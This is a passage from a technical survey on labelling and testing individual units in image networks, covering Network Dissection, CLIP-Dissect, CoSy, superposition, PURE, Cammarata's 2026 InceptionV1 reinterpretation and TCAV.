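5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04. The unit then counts as a detector for that concept.

The sums run over all images $x$ that have labels of the same type as $c$, so there is one score for the whole collection. To describe a layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that have at least one detector, and call this the number of unique detectors.

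Suppose the whole collection had only 100,000 pixels. A unit's mask would cover about 500 of them. If the label "wheel" covers 1,500 pixels and 300 pixels lie in both masks, the union has 500 + 1,500 − 300 = 1,700 pixels and the IoU is 300/1,700, or about 0.18. The unit's mask is 60% wheel pixels but covers only 20% of all the wheel pixels.

Fixing the active share at 0.5% limits the maximum score. Even if all 500 active pixels lay on wheels, the IoU would be only 500/1,500, or 0.33. If the label "sky" covered 15,000 pixels, a unit that responded only to sky could score at most 0.033 and would not count as a detector.

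### What human raters thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the unit labels for an AlexNet trained to recognize places such as kitchens and coasts. In earlier work, people had described its units from the image patches that activated each unit most. New raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. A unit counted as interpretable if raters accepted its human description. The percentages below cover only those units, and the human descriptions went through a second round of voting.

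| Layer | Interpretable units | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are best in the fifth layer, but 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of the layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's colour and texture labels, which fit only a minority of that layer's units. Textures were still difficult in the fifth layer. Raters accepted 39% of the labels for texture units there, compared with 75% for object units, according to a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017).

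Some disagreements were about which description to use. For one unit in the fourth layer, the method chose "crosswalk" and people had written "horizontal lines". We can't tell from the votes which is right, because raters saw only the regions with the highest activations, and a unit that responds to any set of stripes might respond most strongly to crosswalks.

### The rotation experiment

A layer with 256 units represents each position as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. Earlier research had found that random directions in this space, which mix many units, were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, labels for single units would be no more interesting than labels for random directions.

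Bau and colleagues tested this by multiplying every activation vector in the fifth layer of the AlexNet by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new channel was a mix of all 256 units. The later layers compute $g(f)$ from the original vectors $f$. A network that computes $g(Q^{\top} r)$ from the rotated vectors $r = Qf$ has exactly the same outputs, because $Q^{\top}$ undoes the rotation.

The wheel and grass channels from the earlier sections are a small example of this effect. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the wheel vector (4, 0) into (2.83, −2.83) and the grass vector (0, 2) into (1.41, 1.41). Rotating the class weights (1, −1) in the same way gives (0, −1.41), and the class scores are still 4 and −2. But the first channel is now positive for both wheels and grass, so neither "wheel" nor "grass" describes it accurately.

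After a full rotation, the AlexNet layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotated one from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones, so a network can learn the task about equally well from either.

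The experiment is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with single units much more often than chance would. It also shows that accuracy does not depend on this alignment, and that nobody could detect it from the outputs. But random mixes of units are a weak comparison, because a mix chosen to match "wheel" might still do better than any single unit.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in the older practice of judging units by their top images. One random mix appeared to detect heads consistently when Zhou and colleagues looked at the patches that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the best single unit's.

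### Objections to the score and the labels

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) considers the numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.04 as the cut-off. In the ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass even this cut-off, and about three quarters of Broden's concepts match no unit at all.

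However, Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The cut-off is also well above chance. In the example with 100,000 pixels, a unit whose 500 active pixels were scattered at random would share about 7.5 pixels with the wheel label, for an IoU of 0.004. Because the share of active pixels is fixed, an IoU of 0.3 can be close to the highest possible score.

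These replies justify using the count to compare networks, but they don't make a weak label accurate. In the same example, it would be misleading to call a unit with an IoU of 0.04 a wheel detector. The unit shares only 77 pixels with the wheel label, so about 85% of its strongest responses are to something other than wheels.

Other scores also have problems. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that is active exactly when an image shows a pet. Recall, here the share of the unit's active images that fit the label, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". IoU is perfect only for "pet", because it penalizes labels that also fit images where the unit is inactive.

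The method also depends on its list of concepts. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets either no label or the nearest available one, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. In a possible example, Zhou and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on pictures of places, and a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Units that changed label often kept responding to similar shapes, textures or colours, so this one may have been responding more to a white texture than to dogs.

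Freiesleben's main objection is that Network Dissection, like any method that only records activations, tests only whether a unit is active when a concept is present. In his view, the unit represents the concept only if removing or manipulating it also changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. He also points out that up to 37 units in the ResNet match "airplane", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own unit.

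Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with human concepts and distinguish it from a layer's usefulness for classification. Because they did not claim to measure function, Freiesleben's objection does not undermine their measurements, but it does apply to anyone who uses the labels to explain a prediction. Testing whether a labelled unit matters requires an intervention, such as the unit-removal experiments that members of the same group published in 2020.

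### Combining units

If several units respond to airplanes, a combination of them may match airplanes better than any one does. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this by learning a weight $w_k$ for each unit and each concept. Their predicted mask is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the unit's activation map, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the activation exceeds the unit's threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel belongs to the predicted mask if the result is above one half. Choosing a single unit amounts to setting all weights but one to zero.

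They trained the weights on part of Broden and tested them on other images. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Deciding whether the concept is in the image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

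The exceptions were mostly very small objects or concepts with few training examples, for which good weights are hard to learn. The number of units needed varied by type of concept. Performance at marking pixels with fifth-layer units peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share units. One unit in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helped mark all three animals without being specific to any of them. For many individual pictures of dogs or trains, the best single unit had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold, and the score for the whole collection does not show these failures.

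Net2Vec weakens the case for one unit per concept, but it doesn't contradict the rotation experiment, because single units can match concepts better than random combinations of units do and still match them worse than combinations fitted to labelled data. The fitted weights show that the layer contains information about sheep, but not that later layers use it.

### Combining concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combines labels rather than units, describing each unit with a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Trying every formula would take too long, so the method uses beam search. It starts with single concepts, keeps the ten with the highest IoU, extends each with another concept, and again keeps the best ten, repeating until the formulas reach a set length.

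In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raised this to 0.12. One with ten, which included volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other places but excluded football fields, raised it to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, for which Broden has no single label.

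Some of the improvement is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still keep a short one when no longer formula matches better. A person still has to interpret the long formulas. Mu and Andreas read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a description of vertical rails, which is plausible but appears nowhere in the formula. They inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that the rest responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

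Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that always finds it, but a better search doesn't help with activations below the threshold. To cover these, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide each unit's activations into ranges by clustering and look for a separate formula for each range. A unit might respond strongly to one pattern and moderately to another, and a formula for the top 0.5% of activations would describe only the first.

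### Labels without masks

Drawing masks for a thousand concepts is expensive, and adding a new concept means drawing more. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replace the masks with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption similar. CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

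1. Use CLIP to compute how well each image in a collection fits each word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Run the network on the same images and average the unit's activations over all positions, which gives one number per image.
3. Choose the word whose pattern of fit across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activation.

The similarity measure used in the last step greatly affects how often the labels are correct. Oikarinen and Weng tested four measures on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the correct label is the name of the class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list and images from ImageNet, ordinary cosine similarity chose the correct name for 15.9% of the units. Their preferred measure, which gives most weight to the images that activate the unit most and penalizes words that would fit most units, chose the correct name for 95.0%.

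They also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on places, using Broden's images and labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled 58.1% of the units correctly and Network Dissection 43.8%, even though only Network Dissection used the masks. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours.

Output units are an easy test because they are trained to match named classes. Hidden units are not, and people judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. CLIP-Dissect also averages over positions, which discards where in the image the unit responds. It depends on how well CLIP can interpret the images, so it would probably fail on specialized material such as astronomical photographs.

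Oikarinen and Weng also found that, in the final layer of the ResNet-50, a larger weight between a hidden unit and a class tended to go with a closer match between the unit's label and the class name. This is some evidence that labels relate to function, since the weight determines how the unit affects the class score. But the correlation over all two million weights was 0.12, which is far too weak to infer a unit's role from its label.

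*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) trains a small extra network to reproduce CLIP's vector for an image from the classifier's activations in several layers. The similarity between the network's output and CLIP's vector for a word, such as "feather", is the concept's score. Applying Grad-CAM to this score instead of a class score gives a heatmap for "feather". To measure how much the concept contributes to a prediction, *CE-FAM* replaces the values of the concept's most important channels with an average value, one channel after another, and records how far the class probability falls.

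On Broden, heatmaps are scored from 0, which is as good as a random region, to 1, which is ideal. Using only the best-ranked candidate for each concept in a ResNet-50, CE-FAM averaged 0.239 and CLIP-Dissect 0.220. CE-FAM scored above 0.5 in 14.9% of cases and CLIP-Dissect in 10.5%. Combining units improves the scores, but the regions are still usually wrong.

The heatmap also explains the extra network's score, which the classifier never computes. The contribution is more informative about the classifier because it comes from changing the activations. In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow regions of the picture, the network classified the bird correctly.

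### Testing labels with generated images

Many methods assign labels to hidden units, but nobody knows the right labels, so researchers need another way to check them. If "submarine" is the right label for a unit, new pictures of submarines should activate it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests this by generating a set of pictures from the label with a text-to-image model, then comparing the unit's average activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images.

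The main score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image does. For example, if the generated images give activations of 5 and 3 and the controls give 1, 2 and 4, the generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A label unrelated to the unit should score around 0.5.

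Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output units of four ImageNet networks. The correct class names averaged 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested labels for 50 units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95. INVERT averaged 0.96, but it has an advantage because it selects labels using AUC, which measures how well the unit separates images with the label from images without it. MILAN, which trains a model to write captions for a unit's top images, averaged 0.44, no better than random labels. It often produced vague descriptions such as "white areas", which are hard to turn into pictures, so part of its low score may be due to the image generator. In a ResNet-18, labels were generally less accurate in the earlier layers.

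CoSy is a stronger test than asking people about the top images, because the label has to predict how the unit responds to new images. But it tests only whether the named concept activates the unit. The label "dog" can still get an AUC near 1 for a unit that responds to both dogs and cars, and so can "poodle" for a unit that responds to all dogs. IoU would penalize both labels, so it is best to use the two tests together.

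### Units that respond to the absence of a concept

All these labels describe what makes a unit more active. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied concepts that make it less active. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

Such a unit needs only a negative weight on an input that detects the concept and a source of positive activation. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the wheel channel and subtracts the grass channel. For the vectors (4, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), it computes 4, 2, −2 and −2, and the ReLU turns the last two into zeros. Its top images would show wheels with little or no grass, so it would look like a wheel unit, and the images wouldn't show that grass suppresses it. The activations after the ReLU don't help much either, because they are zero both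 for images with mostly grass and for images with neither pattern.

Hesse and colleagues therefore look for the image patches that push a unit's value lowest before the ReLU. To check that these patches really suppress the unit, they took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. These are the average activations for units in the final layer before the classifier:

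| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches show that a pasted square by itself has little effect. The least activating patches reduced the average by more than two thirds in both networks, even though most of what had originally activated the units was still visible. Unlike an overlap score, this result is causal evidence about the units' responses.

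The same experiment shows that NOT in a compositional explanation need not mean that the excluded concept suppresses the unit. For units whose formula excluded a concept, Hesse and colleagues pasted in a patch of that concept. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch. "NOT blue" means that the unit's active regions rarely overlap with blue ones in Broden, which can happen even if blue has no effect on the unit.

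One ResNet-50 unit that was important for recognizing Border Collies responded to features of that breed, and patches showing Leonbergers, another breed, suppressed it. Ruling out similar breeds would be a sensible way to tell dogs apart. The examples of suppressing patches were few and hand-picked, though, so it isn't clear how often a unit's suppressing patches show a concept that a person could name.

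Overlooking such effects can leave a shortcut in place. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant case did. A common remedy is to penalize the network during training when the heatmap for the correct class highlights the patch. This stopped the network from relying heavily on the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but the network could still treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When the researchers put patches on malignant cases instead, the network classified only 17% of those correctly. Penalizing the patch in the heatmap for "malignant" as well raised this to only 43%.

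## Units that respond to several kinds of image

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. After Olah and colleagues described it in 2020, it became the standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several apparently unrelated patterns. Network Dissection would give it one label at most, and neither "cat" nor "car" would cover all of its strongest responses.

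The unit may have two separate roles, or it may detect one pattern that cat faces and car fronts share. Nick Cammarata, who helped describe it in 2020, now holds the second view. Polysemanticity only describes what activates a unit, and it can have more than one cause. For example, rotating the wheel and grass channels by 45 degrees produced a channel that responded to both, although there were as many channels as patterns. The leading explanation in the years after 2020 was a different one, superposition.

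### More features than units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition as representing more features than a layer has dimensions, which here are its units. A feature is roughly any property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature has its own pattern of activation across several units, and each unit takes part in several patterns.

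This invented layer stores six features in four units:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coral | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit can detect cat faces by adding units 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. It outputs 1 for a cat face. Car fronts, mazes, lipstick and boars each activate only one of the two units, so the output is 0. Coral activates neither, and the ReLU turns −1 into 0. Five similar units can detect the other features. The layer therefore distinguishes all six features, even though each of its four units responds to three unrelated ones.

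The scheme fails when features occur together. An image with a cat face and coral produces (1, 1, 1, 1), so all six detectors give 1. Such failures are less common when the features are rarer. If each feature appears independently in 1% of images, about one in 40 of the images with any feature has more than one, compared with nine in ten if each appears in half of the images.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. Their toy model compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover it:

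$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on important features. In one experiment, the model had to fit five features into two numbers. When the features were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. Without the final ReLU, the model never stored more than two, because it could not remove small false readings.

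The researchers invented the features, so they knew exactly what the model was storing. Nobody has a list of the features stored by a network trained on photographs, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

If real layers work like this, single units are the wrong things to name. Unit 1 in the table has no good name, but the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) means only "cat face". This is why many researchers moved from units to directions, clusters of activation vectors and sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. This revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic units into features that each responded to fewer kinds of thing.

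### Splitting one unit's responses

An approach that takes less computation is to collect the images that most activate one unit and cluster them. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) clusters these images by the activations of the whole layer. In the table, cat faces, car fronts and mazes all give unit 1 the same activation, but they differ in units 2, 3 and 4, so clustering the full vectors would separate them. Each cluster then gives a direction that represents one of the unit's meanings.

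The weakness of this approach is that the layer also responds to everything else in the picture. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE* (2024), therefore cluster the images by what caused the unit to respond. For unit $k$ and each unit $i$ in the layer below, they compute

$$R_i = a'_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a'_i},$$

the lower unit's activation times the rate at which it affects unit $k$. This is a simple form of layer-wise relevance propagation, started from a hidden unit instead of a logit. They compute the list of these values for the unit's top 100 images and run k-means on the lists. Each cluster centre becomes a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the virtual unit with the nearest centre.

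Suppose a unit adds a fur channel and a channel for maze-like lines, and ignores a third channel for boats. A dog produces the activations (3, 0, 0), a dog on a boat produces (3, 0, 5), and a maze produces (0, 3, 0). K-means with two clusters would group the plain dog with the maze, because the boat activation puts the plain dog farther from the other dog than from the maze. Since the unit ignores the boat channel, that channel's $R_i$ is zero. The lists become (3, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and k-means groups the two dogs together.

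Dreyer and colleagues found real cases like this, including a ResNet unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's overall activations differed greatly between the unit's top images because some also contained airplanes or boats.

PURE was tested on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, mostly with two clusters per unit. Each split was scored by cropping every image to the part that activated the unit and comparing the crops' CLIP vectors, which should be similar within a cluster and different between clusters. PURE separated the crops better than clustering by activations did, and came close to clustering the crops directly by appearance, using vectors from the vision model DINOv2. The same held for three, four and five clusters.

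Some units had clusters showing clearly different things, such as lipstick and boars. Another unit's two clusters showed white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. Other units, including one for lines and one for coral-like structures, showed little difference between clusters. But the score depends on how CLIP measures similarity, and Dreyer and colleagues say that tests with people or in controlled settings are still needed.

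### Testing the label of each cluster

A cluster of top images suggests a label, but the label may be wrong. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test:

1. Keep only units whose 99th-percentile activation is far above their median. A unit with a flatter distribution may not distinguish anything in particular.
2. Take each remaining unit's top 20 images, crop them to the most active region, and cluster the crops. The silhouette score determines the number of clusters.
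3. Use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting labels for each cluster.
4. Generate new images from each label, as CoSy does, and measure how consistently they activate the unit strongly. This is the activation rate.

The images that most strongly activated unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 suggested two labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Generated images of curly coats had an activation rate of 0.98, while those of beards had a rate of only 0.26. A description based on the top images alone would therefore have been wrong.

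On a ResNet-50, the method's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect using the same list of common words. Selection probably explains part of that gap, since the method excludes units without a sharp response and discards labels with low activation rates. On the output units, where the correct label is the class name, the average similarity between the chosen label and the class name was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.791 for the new method and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. The new method's main benefit therefore seems to be catching bad labels rather than proposing better ones.

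### Why two clusters need not mean two functions

Clustering alone cannot show that a unit has more than one function. K-means with $K = 2$ splits every unit in two. The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so choosing the number of clusters with the best score also gives at least two, unless the researcher adds a separate rule for leaving a unit whole.

Well-separated clusters are better evidence that a unit has several functions, but a single function can still produce them. The two clusters of white spots might come from a unit that detects white spots on a dark background. CLIP places the clusters far apart because only one shows a bird, but that difference may not affect the unit's response. Verification with generated images does not help, because "spotted wing" and "spotted dark object" would both pass.

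PURE has a related problem, because a unit can respond to the same thing for different reasons. The car unit that Olah and colleagues studied receives positive weights from both window units and wheel units. If some photographs show mostly windows and others mostly wheels, clustering them by what caused the unit to respond would split them into two groups, even though the unit detects cars in both.

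The method also shows only what activates the unit, not how later layers use its output. If a dog and a maze both give a unit the activation 3, the next layer receives the same number from it either way, because the virtual units do not exist in the network. Later layers can treat the two cases differently only by also using other units, as the cat-face detector in the table uses unit 2. Finding out whether they do requires following the weights forward.

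*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in the language model Llama 3.1 that is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of a Gospel. Clustering the prompts by subject would separate them, but in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to produce the word "John".

### Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1

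In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. It also covers language models, but its argument begins with the two InceptionV1 examples that had convinced many researchers, including him, of superposition.

Nick Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car unit detects V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, describes experiments in which narrow fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also activated the unit, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

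The older interpretation relied on images optimized to activate the unit as strongly as possible. ImageNet contains so many animals that the optimization tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the unit look like an animal detector. Cammarata's group constrained the optimization to stay close to how real photographs activate the unit. They also generated images that suppress the unit, which are more persuasive evidence. Wheels should not suppress a unit for "cats or cars", but they may well suppress a unit for pointed shapes.

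The other example is a circuit in which a car unit appeared to feed into dog units in the next layer. Olah and colleagues took this as superposition, with the network storing "car" as a pattern across the dog units for later units to recover. Cammarata writes that no later unit recovers that pattern, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's group traced gradients and removed connections, and concluded that the supposed dog units detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Later circuits for both cars and dogs use that information.

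This argument is stronger than the one about V shapes. Superposition is useful to a network only if something can separate the features again, as the six detectors do in the earlier example. If nothing does this for cars, the pattern across the dog units is not a stored "car" feature, even if those units respond to cars.

### Changing the architecture and the number of units

Even if both examples were misread, InceptionV1's last layer remains a problem, because researchers could interpret almost none of its units. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that made the late layers hard to train well. He made architectural changes of a kind now common in newer networks, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the last-layer units were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every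 size. A single unit covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate units for specific kinds.

If units were unreadable only because there were too few of them for the features in the data, changing the architecture alone should not have made them readable. It did, which is good evidence that a shortage of units was not the whole cause. The new networks could still have superposition elsewhere. Many modern architectures add each block's output to a running sum that later blocks share, and features could be in superposition in that sum even when the units appear readable.

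Leiphone also describes a direct test of whether a shortage of units leads to superposition. Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 units became broader versions of the old ones, rather than the mixtures of unrelated patterns expected from superposition. For example, one unit for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors for different angles.

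But this result may be weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues stored extra features only when the features were rare, and otherwise kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so their theory predicts little superposition in an early layer. Squeezing a late layer, which has to represent rarer features such as individual dog breeds, would be a better test. The comparison of networks of different sizes comes closer to that test, and its results do support Cammarata's view.

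The figure of 99 to 100% also depends on what counts as one thing. Cammarata thinks most units that still seem polysemantic developed through "recursive generalization", spreading step by step from one pattern to related ones. Leiphone gives the example of a unit that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but the unit still responds to both dogs and broccoli, so a person can't tell from its activation alone which of them a new photograph contains.

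People are also good at finding a story that connects almost any two pictures. Cammarata partly answers this objection. He retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least readable units during training, and they spread into neighbouring patterns. It would also help to ask judges to describe real units and random mixtures of units without knowing which is which. If they found equally good stories for the mixtures, the high percentage would mean little.

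The evidence from sparse autoencoders is mixed. Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's experiments the autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original units, which suggests that the autoencoders were creating mixtures instead of removing them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* suggests the opposite, at least for the units its autoencoders split. The extra curve detectors are weaker evidence for superposition, because a curve at an angle between those of two neighbouring curve units may simply activate both. The layer would then be spreading one feature over related units rather than packing unrelated features into the same units.

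### Replies, and what follows for clustering

The essay drew enthusiasm and some sharp criticism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. These replies mainly concern whether the essay changes the prospects for understanding large models, and they do not dispute the reading of the InceptionV1 units. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of units matter.

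The follow-up studies are all about language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay, is the most relevant here. It groups the occasions when a unit is active by the circuits involved, including the later units that use its output, which PURE leaves out. Most units had a single group or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai objects that the companion paper measured sparsity in only one model. Across 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their units for each word or word fragment, but more units in total. That makes a full account of a prediction longer, but it does not show that individual units are polysemantic.

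If superposition is common, a unit's activation clusters probably represent separate features, so it makes sense to split the unit or to ignore units and cluster whole activation vectors. If Cammarata is right, the clusters are often examples of one broader pattern, and treating them as separate features hides what the unit does. In that case, "cat face" and "car front" would accurately name two clusters of photographs but describe the unit poorly.

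The evidence so far supports Cammarata on the two famous InceptionV1 examples, but doesn't show how common superposition is in other networks. Testing a unit on new images can often settle what it detects. A round-faced Persian cat seen from the front should activate unit 55 strongly if the unit detects cat faces, and weakly or not at all if it detects V shapes. A plain drawing of a V should activate it strongly only if it detects V shapes. Such images are easy to make, so it would be sensible to try them before splitting any unit in two.

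## Testing whether a unit or concept affects the output

New images can show what a unit detects, but the layers above may not use its activation. A convolutional network applies every filter at every position, whether or not the result matters for that image. Suppose a later unit subtracts twice the grass activation from the wheel activation, then applies a ReLU. At a position where the wheel activation is 4 and the grass activation is 3, the difference is −2 and the output is 0. With the grass activation still at 3, the wheel activation could be anything from 0 to 6 without changing that output.

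Researchers can calculate how the output would respond to a slight change in the activations, add up such responses along a path, or make a large change and run the rest of the network. The third method gives the strongest evidence that a unit or concept affects the output.

### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method that ACE uses to rank its clusters. The user chooses a concept by supplying example images. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", TCAV works as follows:

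1. Record a layer's activations for images of striped things and for random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector $v$.
3. For each zebra image, compute the directional derivative of the zebra logit, which is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations $h$ move along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{y_j(h + \epsilon v) - y_j(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla y_j(h)\cdot v .$$

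4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer of GoogLeNet, this test rejected "dotted" for zebras despite its high score. Concepts that passed include stripes for zebras and red for fire engines. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to rank arms as the most important concept for "dumbbell".

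They also tested TCAV on a problem where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They used each network's accuracy on uncaptioned pictures to measure how much it depended on the picture itself. For cabs, all four networks depended mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score rose along with accuracy on uncaptioned pictures as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

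The score ignores the size of the derivative, so a concept that barely moves the logit can score 1. In the last feature map of a network with average pooling and a linear classifier, the derivative is the same for every image. With class weights of (1, −1), a step along (1, 0) raises the logit by the same amount whether the image shows ten wheels or none. Any single concept vector with a nonzero derivative therefore scores exactly 0 or 1, and intermediate values can only come from averaging over several vectors.

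A derivative also describes only tiny changes. If a photograph already contains more stripes than the network needs, adding a little more changes nothing and the derivative is zero, even though removing all the stripes might change the answer. A positive derivative means that slightly more activation in that direction would have strengthened the prediction, not that the stripes in this photograph contributed to it.

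### Reading a concept and writing it

TCAV moves the activations along a vector that was trained to detect the concept. Adding the concept to an image can move them in a different direction. Suppose that two channels both rise in bright photographs, and that a wheel raises only the first:

| | Dim photograph | Bright photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No wheel | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Wheel | (3, 1) | (5, 3) |

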